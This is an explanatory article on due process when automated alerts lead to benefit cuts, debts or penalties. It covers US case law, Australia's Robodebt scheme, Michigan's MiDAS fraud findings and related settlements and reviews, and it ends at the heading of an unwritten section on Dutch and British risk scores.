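# Due process when automated alerts trigger penalties, suspensions and refusals

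## From a flag to a penalty: the basic ideas

Public bodies and companies use software to search for people who may be breaking a rule or receiving something they aren't entitled to. A welfare agency compares benefit claims with tax records, a bank screens payments for signs of fraud, and a video platform checks uploads against a library of copyrighted works. When such a system marks a person, item or account as suspect, that mark is called a flag, or alert. A flag does no harm until someone acts on it. That action is called the measure, and it may be a debt, a suspended payment, a removed post, a refused loan or a closed account.

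Due process is the fair procedure that a decision-maker owes the affected person before or after a measure. In American law, it includes notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker, according to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to US food aid. Contestability, a more practical notion, is a person's ability to have someone re-examine a measure and reverse it if it is wrong.

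### From data to correction

Most automated measures follow a similar sequence. An organisation collects data, software turns the data into a flag, a member of staff sometimes checks the flag, and the organisation takes a measure. It then notifies the person, who can appeal, and a successful appeal leads to a correction. Notice may also come before the measure, and much of the law is about whether it must. Safeguards and failures can both occur at any stage. Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) collects examples of failures at nearly every stage in American government systems.

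Some errors began in the data. The "No Fly" system, which compared air travellers with a list of suspected terrorists, could not tell similar names apart. More than half of the tens of thousands of matches sent to the government's screening centre between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications, and the system kept two US senators and a four-year-old boy off their flights. Checking a second identifier, such as a date of birth, would be a safeguard.

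Others lay in the software that produced the flag or decision. Colorado launched a new benefits system statewide after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, recommends testing a system's appeal features on real-world cases before launch. It also recommends writing contestability into the supplier's contract, so that nobody can later block a challenge by calling the software a trade secret.

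Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the answers from the Colorado system and similar ones in California and Texas, but the systems still produced large numbers of wrong decisions. Citron attributes this largely to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it.

People also did not get proper notice. One Colorado family received seventy-one conflicting notices about its Medicaid health cover in six months, and elsewhere people lost benefits with no warning. Even a single, timely letter is of little use if it only cites a regulation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) contrasts such boilerplate with a plain explanation that the agency denied the claim because the medical evidence did not establish that the claimant's condition rules out sedentary work. A claimant who reads that explanation knows what evidence to look for.

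An appeal usually starts inside the organisation. In the sequence that *Designing for Contestation* (2021) takes from administrative law, the agency sends notice of its decision with instructions for seeking a review, and then normally reviews the merits itself. A procedure that looks sound in writing can still fail because nobody answers the telephone. *Due Process on Hold* examines the food-aid programme's call centres and uses the term "emergent arbitrariness" for such failures, which do not come from an unlawful rule or a defective letter.

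The last stage, correction, can mean fixing one file or the whole system. In a case over a $206,000 child-support debt, a federal database identified the wrong man, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a California district attorney's office of the mistake. That correction cleared only him, whereas a systemic remedy reaches everyone a faulty system affected, whether or not they appealed. Australia's refunds did this after its Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts.

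### How many flags are false

How much procedure should follow a flag depends partly on how often flags are wrong, which is hard to judge by intuition. Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 1,000,000 people, of whom 1%, or 10,000, are ineligible. Its software flags 90% of the ineligible people and 2% of the eligible ones. It therefore flags 9,000 people correctly and 19,800 people (2% of 990,000) wrongly, so there are more than twice as many false flags (false positives) as correct ones.

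Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be correct. Here it is 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%. The software flags just one eligible person in fifty, yet more than two thirds of the people it flags are eligible. In general, if *p* is the share of people who are ineligible, *s* the share of ineligible people whom the software flags and *f* the share of eligible people whom it flags, then

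precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same software performs very differently as *p* changes:

| Share ineligible | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | about 4% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | about 31% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | about 70% |

With these error rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if more than about 2.2% of recipients are ineligible. An agency that tests its software on a group with a lot of fraud should therefore expect precision to fall when it runs the software on everybody. The last column can also mislead, because an increase in the ineligible share from 1% to 5% more than doubles precision but only reduces the number of eligible people flagged from 19,800 to 19,000.

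A good human check would help a lot. If staff in the 1% case cleared four out of five false flags and kept every correct one, 3,960 eligible people would still face a measure, along with 9,000 ineligible people.

Appeals are a limited guide to how often measures are wrong. Suppose the agency skips the check and stops all 28,800 payments, 2,000 people appeal and 1,600 of them win. The overturn rate, meaning the share of appealed measures that are reversed, is 80%, but reversals make up less than 6% of all measures. Nobody could work out from the appeals that 69% of the measures were wrong.

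### A hearing before the cut-off: *Goldberg v. Kelly*

If most errors never reach an appeal, it matters a good deal whether the person can respond before the measure takes effect or only afterward. The leading American case on this point is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court decision that did not involve computers. Twenty New York City residents sued because officials had stopped, or were about to stop, their welfare payments. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, without anyone determining whether he was right.

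After the suits began, the city adopted a procedure with several checks. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss those doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that payments should stop. The recipient then got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could also send a written statement. If that official agreed as well, payments stopped at once. The recipient could get a full hearing, with the chance to appear and question witnesses, only after that.

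The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had to hold a hearing before stopping aid. Justice William Brennan's opinion emphasized the harm a mistake does to somebody with no other income. Stopping aid during a dispute may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits", and a person who has to find food and shelter each day is in a poor position to fight an agency. Brennan accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people for longer and would probably never get the money back, but he thought prompt hearings and better use of staff could keep that cost down.

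The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, and the state did not have to supply a lawyer. It did need six things, which a later decision of the Court listed:

- timely notice with detailed reasons
- a chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present arguments and evidence orally
- a lawyer, if the recipient chooses to hire one
- an impartial decision-maker
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing
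- a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them

The process included an oral part because most recipients could not write effectively or get professional help with writing. The decision-maker had to be impartial, so it could not be an official who had taken part in the determination under review.

Three justices dissented. Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed to be ineligible, some of them frauds, with little hope of getting the money back. He also thought the majority was enforcing its own idea of fairness rather than the text of the Constitution. The cost of these payments is real. In the earlier example, where 1% of recipients are ineligible, continuing payments until a hearing protects 19,800 eligible people but also means paying 9,000 ineligible ones for some weeks longer. If 95% of flagged recipients were ineligible, Black's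 objection would be much stronger.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) extends this reasoning to algorithms and argues that protection must come before the harm. American courts probably would not go that far, because the Supreme Court drew back from its own rule within six years.

### Weighing the cost: *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Eldridge, a worker with chronic anxiety and back trouble, had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability appeared to have ended. The letter explained why and gave him time to send more evidence. He replied in writing that the agency had one of his conditions wrong and already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped that summer, and he sued for a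 *Goldberg*-style hearing before any cut-off.

Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Supreme Court did not. Due process, wrote Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, is flexible, and what it requires depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, together with the probable value of extra or different safeguards
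3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the extra safeguards would cost

The Court ruled against Eldridge on all three factors. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court assumed that a person who lost them by mistake could often fall back on family income, savings or welfare. Powell conceded that the hardship might still be serious, since a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. On the second factor, the question was mainly medical, and doctors' written reports were more reliable evidence than testimony about a person's household and honesty. Eldridge had also received a summary of the evidence and a chance to respond, and a representative could have read the whole file for him. On the third factor, cost, almost everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and the expense might reduce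 the money available for deserving claimants.

Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, dissented. He called the majority's view that the loss would be limited speculation, and noted that after their benefits were cut off, the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, so that parents and children slept in one bed.

The two sides also disagreed over statistics. Reversals made up 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed and 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% excluding the mistakes that the agency corrected at its own first review. Powell treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. All three figures leave out people who were still disabled but never appealed.

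The decision can support either less or more procedure for automated flags. A match between two databases is documentary evidence, and an agency can argue that a chance to reply in writing is enough. But the Court trusted the documents in Eldridge's case because they were written by specialists who had personally examined the patient. Nobody examines the person before a computer match, and if the matching has a precision of 31%, the second factor strongly favours more procedure.

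### Europe, and private companies

European legal systems reach similar guarantees by other routes. The person has a right to take part in the procedure and be heard, the authority must give reasons, and a court can review the result. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compares national reports and finds that these principles survive automation but change in content. Since 2016 French public bodies have had to tell people when an individual decision rests on automated processing, and to supply the system's rules on request. Germany has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only where the law leaves no discretion. In September 2025 Spain's supreme court gave Civio, a non-profit, access to the source code of a program that decides who qualifies for a social subsidy. Access to code may not help the person affected by a decision much, and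 Ferrari Zumbini warns that disclosure can overwhelm people with technical material they cannot use.

In the United States, constitutional due process constrains only "governmental decisions", in Powell's words. A bank, platform or AI company that closes an account therefore owes the customer whatever a statute or its contract provides, not a *Goldberg* hearing. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found little direct regulation of automated decisions in the private sector, with the notable exception of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Legislatures have since added other rules. In 2026, for example, Colorado replaced its earlier AI law with the Automated Decision-making Act, on which the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) has commented. These laws still leave gaps, so a person's rights after an identical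 false flag can depend on who runs the software.

### When the software makes the rule

In both cases, the Supreme Court assumed that a known rule existed and that the dispute was about how it applied to one person. Citron's central argument is that automation undermines this assumption.

American law separates decisions about individuals from rules for everyone. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court gave due process protection to property owners whose special tax depended on their own circumstances. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it refused individual hearings over an across-the-board tax because not everyone can have a direct voice in a rule that covers so many people. Public rule-making later became the substitute for those hearings. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and responds to them. Software that decides individual cases also makes rules, because the programmers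 who turn a statute into code inevitably interpret it and sometimes change it. The new rule then decides every case, although the public had no comment period and people can't see the rule at their hearings.

Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in any law. Another gave food stamps to students who did not work the required hours. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

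Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her flat, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can raise her food-stamp allowance, but the system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, an error of fact that she could contest at a hearing. A programmer may have excluded people who stay with relatives, which would be a new rule and should have gone through public comment. Or the cause may be the caseworker's answer to a software prompt about whether the woman was a "beggar", a question found in neither federal nor state policy. Because the system kept no record of its steps, she cannot find out what happened or which procedure she should have had.

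Citron argues that a programming mistake can amount to a new rule even if the agency never meant to make one, because courts look at what agencies do. A federal appeals court once held that an agency had in effect adopted a rule because it had followed a supposedly non-binding policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. The argument is persuasive for Colorado, where the software applied its errors far more consistently than that. It also fits systems that produce statistical flags. Choosing the score above which the software flags a person is a policy decision, whoever in the organisation makes it, because it determines how many eligible people will come under suspicion in order to catch a given number of ineligible ones.

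Her other main argument is that courts applying the *Mathews* test assume the cost of an extra safeguard will recur in every later case, as it does with hearings. The cost of expert testimony about software need not recur. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find a faulty rule. No court would order that for one person's food stamps. But if the rule caused all 19,800 false flags in the earlier example, the cost is about $5 a person, and it does not recur once a programmer has fixed the code. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* makes the same point about court orders to improve an algorithm, which carry over to every case the system handles. The saving depends on the errors having a common cause, which nobody knows before paying the expert. Fixing the code helps only future claimants, so those who have already lost money need a systemic remedy as well.

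Citron therefore proposes that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. In her view, hearing officers should be taught that computers make mistakes, and should explain in detail any reliance on a computer's finding. Agencies should normally publish source code. They should also test systems before launch and after every policy change, using cases with known answers written by independent experts. Calo and Citron (2021) go further in *The Automated Administrative State*. They argue that automation can erode the expertise and nimbleness that justify giving agencies power, though they would still allow tools that strengthen those qualities.

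Testing has to cover false flags as well as missed cases, though missed cases get attention more easily. Citron observes that officials may well study and fix the "No Fly" algorithm if a terrorist slips past it and boards a plane, but probably will not if it stops a four-year-old.

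## Automated debt notices in Australia and Michigan

In the 2010s, public agencies in Australia and Michigan used software to look for people who had received benefits without declaring all their earnings. The agencies paid benefits fortnightly or weekly, but their earnings records covered longer periods, so the software spread each total evenly across the period. When the result did not match what a person had reported, the agency asked for an explanation and treated a failure to reply as proof of undeclared earnings. Australia's scheme, Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised debts against recipients. Michigan's system, MiDAS, also issued findings of fraud.

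### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman in Australia earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$13,000 in total, and nothing in the second half. She claims benefits only after losing her job, and correctly reports no income in each of those 13 fortnights. The tax office has only her total for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, A$13,000 is A$500 each, so she seems to have hidden A$500 every fortnight while out of work.

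The size of the false debt depends on the income test. Under a simplified test, a person with no income receives A$600 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned above A$100. With an income of A$500 a fortnight, the woman would be due A$400 instead of A$600. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

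More generally, take someone who reported everything correctly. If *B*(*y*) is the benefit due at income *y*, *yₜ* the person's real income in fortnight *t* and *ȳ* the average, then

apparent debt = sum of [*B*(*yₜ*) − *B*(*ȳ*)] over the fortnights in which the person drew benefit

Benefits fall as income rises, so averaging usually adds to the apparent debt for any fortnight in which a person earned less than their average. Averaging also understates the woman's income during her working months, but she drew no benefit then, so this does not reduce her apparent debt. The method is accurate for someone on a steady wage, but it tends to produce false debts because people mostly claim when they are earning least.

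Averaging was also the wrong legal test. Since July 2010, Australian law had applied the income test to each fortnight separately. Murphy (2021) explained this in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, when he approved the first class-action settlement over Robodebt. His court declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person had probably earned the same income every fortnight. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the minister that many recipients have casual or intermittent work.

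Michigan's software made the same mistake over a shorter period, using employers' quarterly wage reports. A worker who earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then loses her job averages $400 a week over the quarter's 13 weeks. If she claims unemployment benefit for the other nine weeks and truthfully reports no earnings, she seems to have concealed $400 a week.

### From a data match to a debt

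Robodebt worked in five steps:

1. Software divided the pay that the tax office had on record into equal fortnightly amounts. It compared them with the income the person had reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits service.
2. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system automatically sent a letter. It stated that the two sets of figures differed and that the person had to confirm or update their income by a deadline. Otherwise the government would rely on the tax data, which might result in a debt.
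3. The person had to explain the difference, with documents such as payslips and bank statements. From 2016 the department expected most people to do this through an online portal.
4. If the person sent nothing, or not enough, the system assumed that their earlier reports were wrong and the averaged figures right. A second letter demanded repayment and mentioned the right to seek a review.
5. The government collected the money by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts. It also used private debt collectors and could add a penalty.

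Some of the first letters came electronically rather than by post. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* lists email, a Centrelink app and myGov, the government's online account service, among the channels used. Someone who had stopped claiming benefits years earlier might have had little reason to check any of these.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A public inquiry later linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to RNZ's *Australia agrees to record $528 million payout to victims* (2025).

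On paper, the procedure had some of the features that *Goldberg* requires. The letter came before the debt, gave a deadline and invited a reply. But Murphy's account of the letter mentions no explanation that the department would assume equal pay in every fortnight. That omission mattered because the tax office's annual total was often correct, so a person could truthfully confirm it and still receive a debt. Only payslips or bank statements would show when the money had come in.

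### Silence as proof

Normally a party that claims a debt has to prove it. Robodebt reversed that burden of proof, because the government produced an estimate that the recipient had to disprove. Murphy considered it fundamental that the state have a proper legal basis before it asserts a debt. This was especially important here because many recipients were vulnerable and the government had far more information and money than they did.

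There is a reasonable case for asking the recipient first, because she knows when she worked, the agency pays largely on her word, and a real discrepancy between two records is a fair reason to ask her about it. Some of the people who replied did owe money. Of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action, about 202,000 had debts that the department had assessed largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful system had tainted those debts too, because it had prompted the replies. Murphy thought the argument weak, and the first settlement gave these people nothing.

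A data match can therefore be a useful lead. But a failure to reply is evidence of an overpayment only if overpaid people are more likely to stay silent than everyone else. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people, of whom 310 were overpaid, which is the 31% precision of the earlier welfare example. If 40% of each group fail to reply, 124 of the 400 silent people were overpaid. That is still 31%, so the silence adds no information. Even if 60% of the overpaid people stay silent, against 40% of the others, only about 40% of the silent people were overpaid.

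Innocent people had good reasons for not replying adequately. Murphy noted that they often had substantial difficulty producing payslips, bank statements and statements from former employers for periods some years earlier. The department could have asked the employers itself. That would have cost more per case, but the department would have paid to resolve its own uncertainty instead of leaving that work to people who had never had the records or had thrown them away.

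### Michigan's questionnaire and its penalties

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Another was why the claimant had believed they were entitled to the benefits, and one of the answer choices was that they needed the money.

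Claimants had ten days to respond. The agency put many of the questionnaires in online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If a claimant did not answer, or gave answers that matched a pattern the programmers had classed as fraud, MiDAS issued a finding that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Robodebt also drew conclusions from silence, but about income. An unread message is even weaker evidence of intent, because a person who has not seen a question has revealed nothing about their state of mind.

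The penalties were also much heavier. On top of repayment, Michigan law allowed a penalty of up to four times the amount to be repaid, plus interest. If the worker in the earlier example had drawn $300 a week for nine weeks, the agency could demand the $2,700 back and add $10,800, or $13,500 in total before interest. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and taking part of people's wages. Claimants normally had only 30 days to appeal, and someone who had missed the questionnaire could easily miss the finding as well.

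In August 2015, with a federal lawsuit under way, the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. It then re-checked 22,427 fully automated findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, did not involve fraud. A longer review followed, and Robert Charette reported its results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
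| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The well-known 93% therefore comes from the first batch, and the figure for all fully automated findings is 85%. Both figures are the share of fraud findings that were wrong. Some of the people wrongly accused may still have received too much money through an honest mistake. But a precision of 7% or 15% is far too low to support a penalty of four times the sum in dispute.

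The second row suggests that human involvement helped, though perhaps less than the gap implies, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Human involvement was also no guarantee of a correct decision, since more than four in ten of the decisions staff took part in were still wrong.

### What each review could have caught

Legal advice given before Robodebt began could have stopped it. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, said the law required the department to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, told two ministers of advice that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way income was assessed would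 not change. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) takes this account from the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported on the scheme in July 2023.

Both agencies could have caught the arithmetic error in a trial run on recipients whose real weekly or fortnightly pay they already knew. The software would have assigned false debts to people with irregular work. Citron had proposed this kind of test, with known answers, in 2008.

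After launch, a caseworker could have caught individual errors by comparing the dates of a job with the dates of a claim. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). But the caseworker needs the authority to reject the method, because one who faithfully applies an averaging rule will only confirm the software's answer.

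Internal review had the same weakness. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at the Department of Human Services, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her reviewers could correct a wrong figure, but they were unlikely to question the averaging if the person in charge did not know that a tribunal had rejected it.

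By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that re-examined government decisions, had rejected averaging as legally wrong in about 29 cases, or fewer than one for every 10,000 people who received unlawful debts. The department did not appeal, but it applied each decision only to the person who had won. It went on averaging other people's incomes, and the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

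The department's decision not to appeal benefited the government, because an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. In a passage reproduced in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the first-tier decisions, and that the lack of appeals had shielded the government from bad publicity. Recipients considering an appeal could not easily learn that others had already won on the same point. Murphy thought the government should either have followed the rulings or appealed, so that a court could settle the question for everyone.

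Michigan's appeals had a similar limit. A judge could reverse the fraud finding against a claimant who appealed, but the ruling changed neither the software nor the findings against the majority who had not appealed. Many of them had never seen the notice. Individual appeals work well when errors are unrelated, but when one rule produces all the errors, an agency can lose every appeal with little consequence as long as few people appeal.

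Outside watchdogs did not make up for this. *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, reproduces the Royal Commission's preface, which calls the Ombudsman's office, the Office of Legal Services Coordination, the information commissioner's office and the tribunal ineffective. A watchdog that depends on an agency for information can end up protecting the scheme it is investigating. In the Ombudsman's case, Beach recounts, the commission found that the Department of Social Services had been involved in deception to obtain a report that the minister then used.

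Robodebt ended when the legality of its debts came before a court in public. On 19 November 2019 a law firm, Gordon Legal, began a class action. Eight days later, in a test case brought by a recipient named Amato, the government agreed to a declaration that her debt was invalid because the information it had could not show that she owed the amount. Like the earlier tribunal rulings, the *Amato* order concerned one person, but it was a public order of the Federal Court, and the class action was already making the same argument for hundreds of thousands of others. When the government filed its defence to the class action in February 2020, it no longer argued that averaging could establish a debt.

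The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which respond directly to the ignored rulings. It recommended that the departments identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and send them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions about social security. It also called for a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, and for publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It recommended that, unless a law expressly allows it, staff not collect a debt while the person is disputing it, which would protect people even when their appeals take months.

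### Refunds and two Australian settlements

In May 2020 the Australian government announced it would refund every repayment of a debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. Soon afterwards it promised to reduce the unpaid debts to zero. It wrote to eligible people itself. This remedy returned people's money but did not compensate them for the time they had gone without it or for distress.

The class action covered those losses, and the parties settled it on 16 November 2020, the first day of the trial. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, and Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. Each person's share was essentially interest, based on how much money the government had taken and how long it had kept it. Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he wrote that a blunder is usually a likelier explanation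 than a conspiracy. This was part of why he called the deal very favourable.

The Royal Commission then uncovered many thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not had in 2021. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the likely harm. The government settled again in September 2025, without admitting liability. On top of the first settlement, it agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

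Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. He described the case for misfeasance as stronger from 2017 onward, when the problems were already apparent, although no trial ever tested it. The amount each person can receive depends on what happened to the debt:

| Situation | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| The debt came wholly from averaging and the government recovered some or all of it | A$1,750, with no proof of loss |
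| The department recalculated the debt, and it was less than the government had recovered | A$1,750, with no proof of loss |
| The debt came wholly or partly from averaging, but the government recovered nothing | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
| The department recalculated the debt, and it was at least as much as the government had recovered | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
| The debt rested only on income information that the person had supplied | None |

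People in the first four groups can ask for an individual assessment instead. They may then receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for other non-economic harm, plus compensation for financial losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. People in this group must have an individual assessment.

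On 21 October 2026, after the settlement had been approved, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* still gave only expected payment dates. Gordon Legal, which administers the scheme, expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028. By then, some people due individually assessed payments will have waited more than ten years since their first letter. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law to facilitate the payments, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. The government has promised that neither tax nor benefit income tests will reduce them.

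Omni Bridgeway, which helped finance the appeal, sought a commission of A$71.25 million, but Beach allowed A$35 million. The company is challenging that decision, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026). The commission comes out of the A$475 million, so a win for the company would leave less for claimants.

The new settlement also places a burden on victims, who had to register by March 2026, or by May if they were late. The first settlement did not require registration. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants. Even if all of them had unlawful debts, they would make up less than 30% of the 433,000 people who did. One objector warned that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. Any leftover compensation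 goes back to the government. Registration is easier to defend for individual assessments, which need evidence from the claimant, than for a payment of A$1,750 that requires no proof of loss and depends on facts in the government's own files.

News reports put the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts (A$1.763 billion), the first settlement (A$112 million) and the second (up to A$548.5 million). It includes about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected. In the scheme's original budget package, the government had promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years.

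### Bauserman and Cahoo

Michigan refunded about $21 million after its reviews, but compensation depended on lawsuits. The courts spent years deciding whether the victims could sue. Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits after losing his job. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded about $19,900, including penalties and interest. It took his tax refunds in June 2015 and later withdrew the accusation. He sued in September 2015 on behalf of himself and others.

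The state replied that Bauserman had sued too late. Michigan law gave claimants six months to begin such a case or give notice of it, and a state appeals court counted from the agency's notices in December. But in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the Michigan Supreme Court counted from the seizure of the refunds, because that was when the agency had deprived him of property. The difference matters for automated measures because, if the period starts with a notice, people who never see it can lose their right to sue before they discover any harm.

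In 2022 the same court held that people could seek damages from the state for this kind of violation of the Michigan constitution's due process clause. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case. The settlement was much smaller than the Australian ones, but the ruling may have a more lasting effect. Without it, a Michigan agency could have taken people's money unlawfully and faced no claim for damages under the state constitution.

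*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* was a separate federal suit against agency officials and companies that had worked on MiDAS. American officials are usually immune from such claims unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, refused to dismiss the due process claims against the officials on grounds of immunity. The court held that, if the claimants' account was true, the agency had taken benefits and property without adequate notice or a chance to be heard first, and that the law against this was already clear. The decision did not settle whether anyone was liable, but it means that officials cannot count on the novelty of the software as a defence, because the right to notice and a hearing is much older.

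### When the software leaves out part of the law

Walter Barry, a disabled man in Michigan, lost his food aid because the state matched its benefit records against a police database of arrest warrants. Barry was not the wanted man; his brother had used his name. Better arithmetic would have fixed income averaging, but it would not have helped Barry. In *Contestability*, the computer scientist Bellovin uses the case to illustrate that an answer is not true just because a computer produced it, and that people still have a right to contest decisions when they are automated.

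In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that a notice violated due process because it attributed the loss of aid to a criminal justice disqualification without giving the details of the warrant or making clear which member of the household it concerned. A recipient who did not know what the accusation was could not gather evidence against it.

The rule was also unlawful. Federal law withholds food aid from people who are fleeing to avoid prosecution or custody, but Michigan disqualified anyone whose name matched a felony warrant. A person may not know that a warrant exists, or may be living openly at the address on the benefit file. The match could show only that there was a warrant, and the state did not check whether the person was fleeing. Better notices would not have corrected the rule, and people like Barry would still have needed to know which warrant had led to their disqualification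 even if the rule had been lawful. The court's decision covered a whole class of recipients, so the state could not resolve the case by restoring one man's aid.

Australia repeated the second fault in a system that penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. People who miss several can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have the payment cancelled for at least four weeks. Until April 2022, the law required cancellation at that last stage if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding.

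Nobody added a step for an official to consider a person's circumstances before payments were cancelled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments between April 2022 and July 2024 because the system went on cancelling automatically. Another 45 lost theirs after the cancellations should have stopped. Some of the 964 may well have missed their appointments without a good excuse, and an official might have cancelled their payments anyway, but no one can tell how many would have kept them. This kind of error could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary appeal, because a person disputing whether she attended an appointment has no reason to suspect that an official should also have considered her circumstances.

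The agencies' quality assurance also failed to detect the unlawful cancellations, and the policy department had not consulted enough with the agency that made the payments when it drafted the law. The department had draft legal advice about the risk in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the Ombudsman's finding that the department had passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself. Pausing the automated process in March would have cost the government a few months of payments to people on incomes below the poverty line.

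The Ombudsman recommended that these cancellations not resume until the department had corrected the errors and had lawful processes in place. He also wanted a plan to find and correct errors on a large scale, not only case by case. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), dealt with the remedy for people who had already lost payments. In the last week of October 2026, the government restarted some of the paused penalties, including cancellations for people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). Welfare groups had opposed the restart because they believed legal problems remained.

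## Risk scores that choose whom to investigate: the Netherlands and Britain

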